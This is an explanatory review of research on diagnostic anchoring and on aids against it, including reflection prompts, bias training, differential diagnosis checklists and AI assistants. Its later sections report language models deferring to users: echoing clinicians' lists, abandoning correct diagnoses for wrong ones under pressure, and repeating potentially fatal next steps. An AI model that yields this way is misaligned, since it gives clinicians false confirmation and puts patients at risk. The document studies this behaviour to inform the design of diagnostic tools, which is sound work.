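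Most of the net loss was among students asked for two alternatives, who corrected 16 wrong answers but changed 26 correct answers to wrong ones. Students asked for six alternatives made 14 changes of each kind, but their share of correct answers still fell by four percentage points, perhaps because some ran out of time and left the final diagnosis blank.

The last column of the table is the most useful for designing an assistant. The students listed the right disease about 70% of the time but chose it only about 40% of the time. In roughly 100 cases, their first impression was wrong but the right disease was among their alternatives, and they corrected themselves in 30. If an assistant had asked these students "What else could it be?", they would often have named the right disease but usually stayed with the wrong one.

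Asking medical students for more alternatives didn't help. Those asked for six managed three on average, and their lists contained the right disease barely more often than the lists of students asked for two. Lambe and colleagues had worried that people who struggle to think of alternatives might conclude there are none and become surer of their first answer. They cite an experiment in which people asked for many alternative outcomes showed more hindsight bias than people asked for a few. But the students' confidence hardly changed in either group.

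Lambe and colleagues offer several reasons why their result differs from earlier ones. Novices may already reason analytically, because they have seen too few patients to recognise a disease at a glance. Their "first impression" may therefore have come from careful thought, leaving little for reflection to add. Nothing in the booklet forced the students to answer quickly, and the researchers suggest that future studies impose a time limit. They also note that their cases were difficult but not complex, since none involved a second disease, whereas earlier benefits had appeared mainly on complex cases. They suspect that students don't know when they are wrong, which would explain why the students gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

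The earlier comparison of students and residents suggests a simpler explanation, that these cases were too hard for these students. Their first impressions were wrong more than half the time, and Mamede and Schmidt would expect reflection to mislead people under those conditions. But reflection does sometimes help inexperienced people. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) reports on 61 final-year students diagnosing skin lesions, and Mamede and Schmidt count it among the studies in which reflection improved accuracy. They also cite an experiment in which it helped fourth-year students in practical clinical examinations.

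### Short prompts and warnings to slow down

A full reflection table would take too long for most consultations, and several researchers have tried something shorter. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) made a four-part prompt from the word SLOW. Doctors ask themselves whether they are *sure*, *look* again for what is lacking or what links the findings, consider the *opposite*, and consider the *worst case*. O'Sullivan and Schofield included the "opposite" step specifically to counter anchoring.

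They tested it online with doctors and senior medical students, who diagnosed ten cases written to provoke particular biases. One group had to complete a checklist based on SLOW after each case. That group got 2.8 cases right on average, compared with 3.1 in the group without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.94 fewer to 0.45 more). One case involved diagnostic momentum, in which a diagnosis comes to be trusted more as it passes from one clinician to the next, much like the heart failure in the triage note. Four of 37 people diagnosed that case correctly with the checklist, and three of 37 did without it.

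The trial was smaller than O'Sullivan and Schofield had planned, because about three-quarters of the 300 people they recruited dropped out or gave unusable answers. They warn that it may have been too small to detect a difference, but the confidence interval excludes the improvement they had hoped for, which was ten percentage points, or one extra case in ten. A more serious concern is that people may not have used the prompt at all. Those who had it took only about two minutes longer over all ten cases, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some just clicked through.

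O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 students and doctors to think aloud while working through the cases, most of them with the prompt. Participants liked the prompt much more than the trial results would suggest, and felt that it made them more thoughtful. Considering the opposite led many who had been wrong to add precautions to their plans, even when they kept the wrong diagnosis. These precautions could limit the harm to patients, for example when a doctor misses a clot but tells the patient to return if the pain gets worse. But the trial did not score the safety of the plans, and the interviews had no independent measure of it. A designer who relied on users' opinions of a prompt like this could easily overestimate how many errors it corrected.

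Other general prompts have done little better. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which residents told to slow down spent more time on their cases but were no more accurate. In another, emergency doctors did no better when they worked slowly and without interruptions. In the studies where reflection helped, doctors had to confront specific findings in the case. Mamede and Schmidt (2017) reviewed 31 empirical studies and concluded that detailed instructions of this kind helped most. General advice such as "be careful and consider all the data" gave inconsistent results.

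*"Consider-the-Opposite" Debiasing to Improve Self-Assessment Accuracy in Anesthesiology Trainees* (2025) tested the technique on doctors' judgements of their own skills. Trainees rated themselves, did the exercise and then rated themselves again. The accuracy of their ratings improved by 1% for technical skills and 5.6% for communication and leadership, but the 5.6% improvement was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. Because the trainees were judging themselves rather than patients, the result is only weak evidence about diagnosis. It is still another reason not to assume that a technique that worked on the price of a used car will work on every judgement.

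### Teaching doctors about their biases

Training is meant to get doctors to ask such questions without a prompt. It usually teaches *cognitive forcing strategies*, rules for stopping to check one's reasoning in situations that often lead to mistakes. For instance, a doctor can make it a rule to look for a second fracture after finding one on an X-ray.

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested bias training on 191 medical students during a four-week placement in emergency medicine. They trained 145 students and used the other 46 as a control group. In the final examination, the students diagnosed computer-based cases, including two with more than one correct diagnosis. Students who stopped at the first diagnosis would miss the rest, a form of premature closure. Two other cases had an uncommon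 diagnosis that students might overlook in favour of one that came to mind more easily. The training did not reduce the students' errors.

Jenkins and Youngstrom had more success in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Debiasing Improves Assessment and Treatment Selection*. They randomised 137 mental health professionals and tested them on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. Those who learned about common reasoning errors and ways to avoid them made fewer diagnostic errors than those who did not.

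Both trials used cases designed to provoke the errors covered in the training, so that design can't explain the difference. But Jenkins and Youngstrom trained professionals on a single diagnostic problem. They may have known enough about the condition to act on a warning, whereas a student who remembers to look for a second diagnosis still has to recognise it. No one has tested this explanation by giving both kinds of training to the same people.

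Training often makes people better at talking about bias without making them better at diagnosis. Hartigan and colleagues describe a course after which internal medicine residents recognised biases more readily, but the researchers who ran it did not check whether the residents made fewer errors with patients. A workshop in which teachers helped family medicine residents apply what they had learned to patients in the clinic did not improve the residents' ability to recognise when they were at risk of bias. Zwaan's physicians agreed poorly on which biases were present in a case they had already read to the end, so it would be surprising if doctors could reliably detect bias in their own thinking as it happens.

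Results outside medicine are somewhat better but have a similar weakness. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants. On average, the training made students somewhat less likely to show the bias it targeted (g = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of methodological bias, and they could not tell whether the improvement carried over to decisions outside the classroom.

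### The average effect and what it hides

Before running their experiment, Lambe, Kelly and two colleagues reviewed studies of ways to improve diagnostic reasoning. They found that guided reflection was the most consistently successful method, with benefits in five studies. Four of the five came from Mamede and Schmidt's group, who acknowledge that most research on deliberate reflection is their own. This is no reason to dismiss their work, but other researchers have had mixed results. The fifth study, of fourth-year students in practical examinations, found a benefit, while the experiments by Ilgen and Lambe described above did not.

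Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022) give the best overall estimate in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*. They combined 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 participants, on tools meant to improve a doctor's or student's reasoning at work. The results varied a good deal until they removed three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand. Without those three, the tools improved diagnostic accuracy by g = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), which means a typical person using a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one.

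Staal and colleagues call this improvement small but clinically important and say that hospitals could introduce such tools routinely. They couldn't identify any feature of the tools or the users that led to larger improvements, so the meta-analysis gives designers little help in choosing between tools. It also measures only the net change in accuracy. A tool that led doctors to fix ten wrong diagnoses in a hundred cases and abandon six right ones would look the same as one that led them to fix four and abandon none.

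*Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of attempts to reduce bias in diagnosis. Eight reported better diagnostic accuracy, five reported no improvement, and four did not report on accuracy. Only 30 of the 1,530 participants were fully qualified senior physicians. None of the studies examined decisions about real patients or followed participants long term.

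There is a little evidence from practice, though it concerns discharge rather than diagnosis. Hartigan and colleagues mention hospital doctors who used a guided reflection tool to review patients who had come back after discharge. The doctors changed how they planned discharges, and fewer of their patients returned within 30 days. They were reflecting on cases where something had already gone wrong, and could do so away from the ward.

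A written case contains everything needed for the diagnosis, so a doctor who doubts her answer can only reread it, whereas with a real patient she can order a scan. Lambe and colleagues note that reflection could lead to extra tests, false positives and delays for other patients, which they could not measure with booklets. In an editorial on the 2010 availability experiment, quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Stephen Pauker and John Wong of Tufts Medical Center objected that the researchers had not considered the extra time reflection takes. They wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical" and that the experiment had not shown how to identify when a useful shortcut becomes a harmful bias.

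Mamede and Schmidt hope that doctors can judge this for themselves, since some studies suggest people have a sense of whether their answer is correct. Lambe's students apparently lacked this sense. An assistant could make the choice for the doctor, but it would need some information about the case, and guided reflection was attractive partly because it required none.

Few studies have tested a remedy for anchoring itself. Tung and Melchiorre found that researchers had most often targeted availability bias, confirmation bias and the habit of stopping at the first finding. The recent experiments on anchoring by Al Essa and by Mamede's group examined how doctors are misled but did not test a way to prevent it.

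In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, the residents were already taking longer over the misleading cases. Those who knew less about the distinguishing features took about as long as the others (p = 0.88) and felt about as confident (p = 0.96). An assistant that gave them a general prompt to slow down and think again would have been telling them to do what they were already doing.

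Norman, also a researcher on Sherbino's trial, reached a similar conclusion from earlier research in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016). He argues that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge of diseases has small but consistent benefits. Mamede and Schmidt are much more hopeful about reflection, but they agree that it can't help a doctor who lacks the relevant knowledge.

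## Checklists that supply the alternative diagnoses

A *differential diagnosis checklist* gives a doctor some of the knowledge that reflection can't. It lists conditions that could explain a symptom such as breathlessness, including some that doctors often miss, and the doctor compares them with what she knows about the patient. An assistant could show a checklist without taking a view on which diagnosis is right. But no checklist covers every disease, and a doctor who relies on one may do worse when the patient's disease isn't on it.

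### Seventeen causes of breathlessness

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested checklists that included or omitted the correct diagnosis. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients on a computer. All six patients were breathless, and the same actor played them in short videos. Students could order any of 30 tests and examinations, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of heart sounds, and had to interpret the results themselves.

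Thirty students gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 wrote down every diagnosis they considered and ranked them before choosing. The other 29 did the same but also had an alphabetical list of 17 diagnoses. The researchers made two versions of the list, each with the right diagnosis for three of the patients but not for the other three, and warned students that the answer might not be on it.

| Help given | Right diagnosis on student's own list | Final diagnosis right | Average confidence (10–100) | Minutes per case |
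|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Request to list alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Checklist with the answer | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Checklist without the answer | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

Like the general prompts to reflect, asking students to list alternatives made no significant difference. A checklist that included the correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 percentage points compared with no help, and it helped on both easy and difficult cases. When the checklist omitted the correct diagnosis, students scored six points lower than those who had no help, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.60).

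The students with an incomplete checklist wrote down the right disease about as often as those who had to think of every alternative themselves, but they chose it less often, in 43% of cases compared with 53% for the other group. If that difference is real, the checklist made a wrong disease look more convincing without stopping students from thinking of the right one. Lambe's students in Dublin also named the right disease far more often than they chose it.

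The checklists' effect on confidence is more worrying. After adjusting for whether the final diagnosis was right, Kämmer and colleagues found that students with a checklist were about 10 points more confident than those without help, whether or not the list included the correct diagnosis. A doctor who feels surer after reading an incomplete list has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

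Checklists also added a little over a minute per case after adjustment. Students with checklists didn't order more tests, but every group ordered at least 22 of the 30 on average, and the tests cost them nothing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a list of 17 diseases would lead a doctor to order unnecessary scans.

### How often the list must contain the answer

These results allow a rough calculation of how complete a checklist needs to be. Suppose it contains the right diagnosis with probability *q*. Expected accuracy is then

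0.75*q* + 0.43(1 − *q*) = 0.43 + 0.32*q*.

When *q* is above 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19, this is higher than the 0.49 students achieved without help. When *q* is above 0.10/0.32, or about 0.31, it is also higher than the 0.53 they achieved by listing their own alternatives. On these figures, a checklist would be worth using even if it omitted the right disease two times out of three.

The thresholds are very uncertain because each checklist result comes from only 87 diagnoses. After adjustment for case difficulty, a checklist that included the correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 23 points compared with no help (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). A checklist without it lowered accuracy by 3 points (interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9). These estimates put the first threshold at about 0.12, but it would be about 0.58 if the true loss were 15 points and the gain only 11. If checklists without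 the correct diagnosis also helped, there would be no threshold.

The formula also assumes that accuracy with an incomplete list stays at 0.43 however often the list is incomplete. The Berlin students had a warning, and the list lacked the correct diagnosis for half their patients. Doctors who used a list that was nearly always complete might come to trust it and do worse when it wasn't. Those cases would probably involve uncommon diseases, which doctors are already more likely to overlook.

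Applying these thresholds to experienced doctors would also be a mistake. The students were wrong about half the time without help, so a good list could correct many errors. A doctor who is nearly always right has less to gain from a complete list and more correct diagnoses to lose to an incomplete one. The experiment can't separate corrections from new errors because nobody recorded the students' diagnoses before they saw the list.

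### Before or after the doctor has a diagnosis

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the timing of a list of possible diagnoses matters. In the study, 297 British general practitioners (GPs) were asked to diagnose nine simulated patients online. In each case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. For instance, one patient had a pulmonary embolism that could be mistaken for a chest infection.

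All the GPs began with a short description of the patient and the reason for the visit, then asked for whatever information they wanted. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. The list had 17 entries on average, always included the correct diagnosis and stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds. Another group gathered information and gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of the diseases that their questions had not ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

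GPs without a list diagnosed 63% of cases correctly, compared with 69% for those given the early list and 65% for those given the late list. Only the early list produced a significant improvement. The researchers calculated that doctors would need to see the early list for 17 similar patients to get one more diagnosis right, with a confidence interval of 9 to 146 patients.

Kostopoulou, Lionis and other colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Greek family physicians. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (2015) reports a larger benefit from the early list than in Britain. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.67 times as high as without a list, compared with 1.31 times in Britain. In both countries, doctors who saw the list late rarely changed their diagnosis, so a late list corrected few wrong diagnoses and would have spoiled few correct ones.

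Kostopoulou and colleagues had expected this because doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient. Those first ideas influence what they ask and how they interpret the answers. By the time a late list appears, a doctor may have settled on one disease and collected mostly information that fits it. A practical reason to show the list automatically is that doctors don't always know when they need help. In an earlier trial of Isabel, a commercial program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, junior doctors treating children looked at its advice only about 2% of the time.

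The British results don't fully support this explanation. GPs who saw the early list did not ask for more information or take longer to gather it. They may have interpreted the same answers differently, but the experiment didn't measure that. The evidence that an early list works better than a late one is also weaker than it first appears. The early list was significantly better than no list and the late list was not, but the two differed by only four percentage points, and their confidence intervals overlap considerably.

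Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, got a different answer. They gave 16 written cases, half of them very difficult, to 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians. Everyone listed possible diagnoses after reading the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Half of the participants then used Isabel before reading the rest of the case, and the other half used it afterwards. At the end, the early group's lists included the right diagnosis 25% of the time, compared with 30% for the late group (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1 to 8 points).

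The late group also updated their lists after reading the whole case but before using Isabel, which allows a comparison with people who had no help.

| Right diagnosis on the list after reading the whole case | No Isabel yet | Isabel used early | Isabel used late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |

Early use nearly doubled the students' score but did not improve the practising physicians'. Late use seems to have helped everyone, though part of that gain may have come from looking at the case again, since no group took a second look without Isabel. Late use took 189 seconds per case, compared with 89 for early use.

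The two sets of experiments may disagree because they measured different things. Sibbald and colleagues asked people to revise a list, which is easier than abandoning a diagnosis because people can add a disease without giving anything up. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, students and doctors added at least one clinically important diagnosis after using Isabel in 12.5% of 751 case episodes, and they deleted no clinically significant ones. But they dropped 64 important tests from their plans, so even an aid that leaves every correct diagnosis on the list can make a patient's care worse.

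If the doctor sees the list before she names a diagnosis, the designer also can't calculate a correction rate or a backfire rate. Mamede and Schmidt's findings give another reason to let her name one first, though they tested reflection rather than lists.

### From simulated patients to an emergency department

*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) tested a list of possible diagnoses built into the software that GPs use for patient records. The list appeared when the GP entered the reason for the visit, and its order changed as the GP recorded symptoms. In a mock surgery in London, 34 GPs each saw twelve patients played by actors, six without the list and, on a later day, six with it.

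Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. Consultations took an average of 14.4 minutes with the list and 13.7 without, and GPs ordered 2.8 tests per patient instead of 2.5, but neither of these two increases was significant. The actors were equally satisfied with both kinds of consultation, and the GPs rated the software a little above the middle of the scale.

The list always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Kostopoulou and colleagues looked for a practice effect within each session and found no significant one. But in the first session, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by an estimated 10% with each successive patient. If that rise was real and continued over six patients, it would more than account for the improvement. The GPs also became more certain of their diagnoses, by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

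*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much harder test, in which four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel. The trial included 1,204 patients with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. When Isabel was available, study nurses urged the doctor to use it straight after examining the patient.

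Isabel's list of suggestions should have been complete enough to help. Hautz and colleagues cite a review in which the list included the right diagnosis 89% of the time. Putting 0.89 into the formula from the Berlin experiment gives an accuracy of 71%, 22 percentage points higher than the students achieved without help.

Isabel did not significantly improve patients' outcomes. The researchers counted patients who died, needed unscheduled care or received a different diagnosis within two weeks, along with those who moved unexpectedly from a ward to intensive care within a day. The figure was 18% both with and without Isabel (adjusted odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). This measure is blunt because patients can return to hospital even when the first diagnosis was right. A changed diagnosis is closer to what a checklist should prevent, and it occurred in 7% of patients with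 Isabel and 9% without, but the difference was not significant.

The doctors may not have acted on the suggestions. They recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79% of patients when they had Isabel and 78% when they did not. Hautz and colleagues add that a list of diagnoses can't fix some errors that doctors make in a busy department, such as failing to collect important information. The Swiss residents also discussed every patient with a senior doctor, who may already have suggested the diagnoses they had missed.

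The trial doesn't settle the question of timing. The doctors used Isabel before ordering further tests but after taking the patient's history and examining them, when they probably already had a diagnosis in mind. The British GPs saw their early list before asking any questions.

### Findings that separate look-alike diseases

A list of possible diagnoses still leaves the doctor to decide which one fits. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues tried to prepare doctors for that choice by teaching them which findings distinguish similar diseases (*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, 2020). They recruited 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Some studied diseases that cause long-lasting diarrhoea, and the rest studied diseases that cause jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes.

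The residents first diagnosed a written case and filled in a guided reflection table. They then underlined the findings that several diseases shared, circled those that belonged to only one, and listed the findings that would help them decide. Finally, they compared their tables with ones completed by four experts and marked what they had overlooked. The exercise took two hours.

A week later, in what seemed to be a separate study, the researchers planted a bias as in the 2010 Rotterdam experiment. Each resident evaluated several diagnoses, including one of either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. The residents then diagnosed six new cases, three resembling each disease but all with other causes.

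On the three cases that resembled the planted disease, residents who had studied that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.24 for those who had studied the other group (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.05 to 0.27). They also gave the planted disease as their answer half as often.

On the other three cases, for which the second group had studied the relevant diseases, the same two groups scored 0.36 and 0.41, not a significant difference. The exercise therefore seems to have helped mainly when something was leading the residents towards a wrong answer. Among the Dutch residents, too, knowing the distinguishing findings helped only when a case contained a misleading clue.

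The experiment tested availability bias rather than anchoring, and it covered only two groups of diseases. The better score was still only 0.40. Mamede and colleagues don't know whether the protection lasts beyond a week. They compared residents who had studied the relevant diseases with residents who had studied other diseases, so they can't show that contrasting the diseases works better than reading about each one separately.

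Still, the result suggests a more useful challenge than a list of 17 names. An assistant helping the doctor with the breathless patient could tell her that swelling in both legs is more typical of heart failure, while swelling in only one suggests a clot, and ask which she had seen. She might already know, or could check. If both legs were swollen, the exchange would give her some support for a correct diagnosis of heart failure instead of just making her doubt it. One such finding would rarely rule a clot in or out, so the assistant would also have to tell her how much weight to give it.

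The software in the London experiment came fairly close to this. GPs could click on a suggested diagnosis to see its symptoms and signs, then record which ones the patient had. But the software showed the findings for one disease at a time and didn't pick out those that distinguished it from the diagnosis the GP favoured. The Brazilian residents learned the distinctions a week in advance, so neither experiment shows what would happen if an assistant pointed out a single distinguishing finding while the doctor was deciding.

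To help a doctor tell two diseases apart, the assistant would have to choose which two to compare. If it compared heart failure with pneumonia when the patient had a clot, even accurate advice would steer the doctor away from the right answer. When a language model makes that choice, the doctor can anchor on the diagnosis it suggests.

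## Trials of who gives an opinion first, the doctor or the AI

A doctor can guard against anchoring on a language model's diagnosis by reaching her own before she reads it. But if she then types her diagnosis into the conversation, the model's answer may shift towards hers, which would make it a less independent second opinion. Researchers have found both kinds of anchoring, and preventing one can cause the other unless the software keeps the two opinions separate.

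### Two trials on the same six cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 however they liked, alongside their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

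Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and marking scheme to test whether a fixed procedure would help more than free access. They recruited 70 clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, in the winter of 2024–25. They wrote a long prompt telling GPT-4 how to work with a clinician, but didn't retrain the model.

In the AI-first workflow, 27 clinicians pasted in the case and saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. In the AI-second workflow, 43 clinicians first answered using sources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted in the case and their answers. After reading the AI's response, they chose whether to revise their answers.

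In both workflows, GPT-4 was prompted to analyse the case independently and then compare its opinion with the clinician's. The comparison was a table of possible diagnoses, showing whether each came from the clinician, the AI or both, with a short comment on the evidence for and against it. The clinician could then discuss any of it with the AI. The table was optional in the AI-first workflow. In the AI-second workflow it was meant to appear automatically, but GPT-4 left it out in 10% of cases.

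| Source of the answers | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with usual sources | 146 | 75% |
| Clinicians, AI second | 146 | 82% |
| Clinicians, AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

These scores are marks out of 19, not the percentage of diagnoses that were correct. Clinicians could earn 12 marks for listing evidence for and against three diagnoses, but only four for the final diagnosis and next steps.

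Both workflows scored higher than the usual sources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The AI-first group scored 3 percentage points higher than the AI-second group (95% confidence interval, 1.7 lower to 7.6 higher), but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the four marks for the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9% (interval, 1.1% to 16%). This was a secondary outcome, and the test did not adjust for differences between individual clinicians.

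The score for usual sources came from the AI-second group's own first answers, so no one revised their answers without the AI. Some of that group's improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case. Mamede and Schmidt report that a second look can help by itself.

The AI also made some answers worse. After the AI-second group saw its response, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by one point. A correction rate or backfire rate can't be calculated from these figures because they combine the diagnosis and the next steps.

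Clinicians took an average of 631 seconds a case in the AI-first workflow and 688 in the AI-second workflow, which was not a significant difference. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six clinicians who had not always followed the instructions. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, but people who volunteer for a study of AI probably like it more than most doctors do.

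### What has changed since 2024

Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the procedure rather than to a stronger model. This is a reasonable inference, since GPT-4 alone had a median score of 89.5%, slightly lower than in Goh's trial. But the clinicians in the later trial were also more used to AI, and nobody randomised people between the procedure and free access to the AI.

Other recent studies also found benefits. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' top three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 62% without, after adjustment. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a trial of treatment decisions, found that GPT-4 raised physicians' scores but took more of their time.

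AI systems have improved a great deal. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

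### The AI's list moved towards the clinician's

During the sessions, a member of Everett's team noticed that the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, often resembled what the clinician had just typed. The researchers then checked 29 cases from each workflow. In the AI-second cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. To see how much agreement would arise anyway, they compared the same clinicians' lists with analyses from the AI-first workflow, where GPT-4 had seen only the case. Those analyses included all three diagnoses 3% of the time. For next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of the AI-second cases and 24% of the comparisons.

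This check was unplanned and covered only two of the six cases. But the gap in diagnoses is very large, and it appeared even though GPT-4 had instructions to finish its own analysis before considering the clinician's answers.

This overlap weakens the second opinion in two ways. The AI offered five diagnoses, so when three of them were the clinician's, only two could be ones she had missed. The comparison table would also label a shared diagnosis "both", which she could easily read as independent support. An AI may be right to give a clinician's opinion some weight, since it is evidence about the patient, but if she then treats the AI's agreement as confirmation, she counts her own opinion twice.

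It also complicates the comparison between the two workflows, because only the AI-second group received advice that their own answers had influenced. If the AI-first group made better decisions, the reason may have been better advice rather than the order in which they read it.

### Sixty-one cases with a good opinion, a bad one or none

Several of the same researchers then studied the effect on a larger scale. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times each under three conditions. They tested 21 versions of eight models, varying the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

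In one condition, the model received only the case. In another, it also received an expert's sensible next steps and list of diagnoses, which included the correct one. In the misleading condition, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They again prompted the model to do its own analysis and not mimic the clinician.

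The expert's input made all 21 versions more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The misleading input made them less likely to include it, by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 14 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points with no reasoning and by between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the drop for the Claude models.

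The average gain is nearly four times the average loss, but this does not show that doctors should share their views with the model. The loss came when the clinician had missed the diagnosis, which is when she most needs a second opinion. Lopez and colleagues also could not tell how much of the gain, which came when she already had the right diagnosis on her list, was simple repetition.

The gain may still help a doctor who has listed the right disease but hasn't chosen it, like many of Lambe's students. The expert's input also made every version more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first, while the misleading input made 13 versions less likely to.

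Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could cause. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of the 20 runs. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut that share to 5%. This filter kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps, but it requires running every case many times.

A simpler remedy was to add a sentence to the clinician's input saying she was not confident in her reasoning. In the three models tested, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps.

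### How far models yield to good and bad arguments

Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with the model. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen correctly. These tests used only runs in which the correct diagnosis was already on the model's list.

| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
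|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and LLaMA agreed with the clinician almost regardless of who was right, so their agreement was little evidence that she was correct. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 rarely accepted a bad argument, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the good ones, so a doctor who had spotted a real mistake would usually have failed to change the model's answer.

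The wording mattered too, but its effect differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis 46% of the time when it came with reasons and 17% of the time when it was simply asserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, accepting 43% with reasons and 74% without. A busy doctor would probably type the diagnosis without reasons.

Newer models than these can also be swayed. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a patient with a wrong belief pressed nine models over three rounds. The models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's 23% of the time overall, and 32% of the time when the belief was close to the right answer. Even the two most resistant, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, sometimes switched.

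Doctors probably sway models more than patients do. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same wrong diagnosis, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. On 600 medical exam cases, average accuracy was 52% after the neighbours' opinion and 30% after the clinicians'. A stricter test on GPT-5-mini changed only the description of the source, and accuracy still fell from 72% to 65%. Most of the models were small, so the effect may not be the same size in the strongest ones.

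### The doctor commits first

Asking doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's protects them from anchoring on the AI's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's predictions along with the X-ray, and the other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the predictions.

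| Result | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings that radiologists usually agree on. With so few participants, none of these differences is precise.

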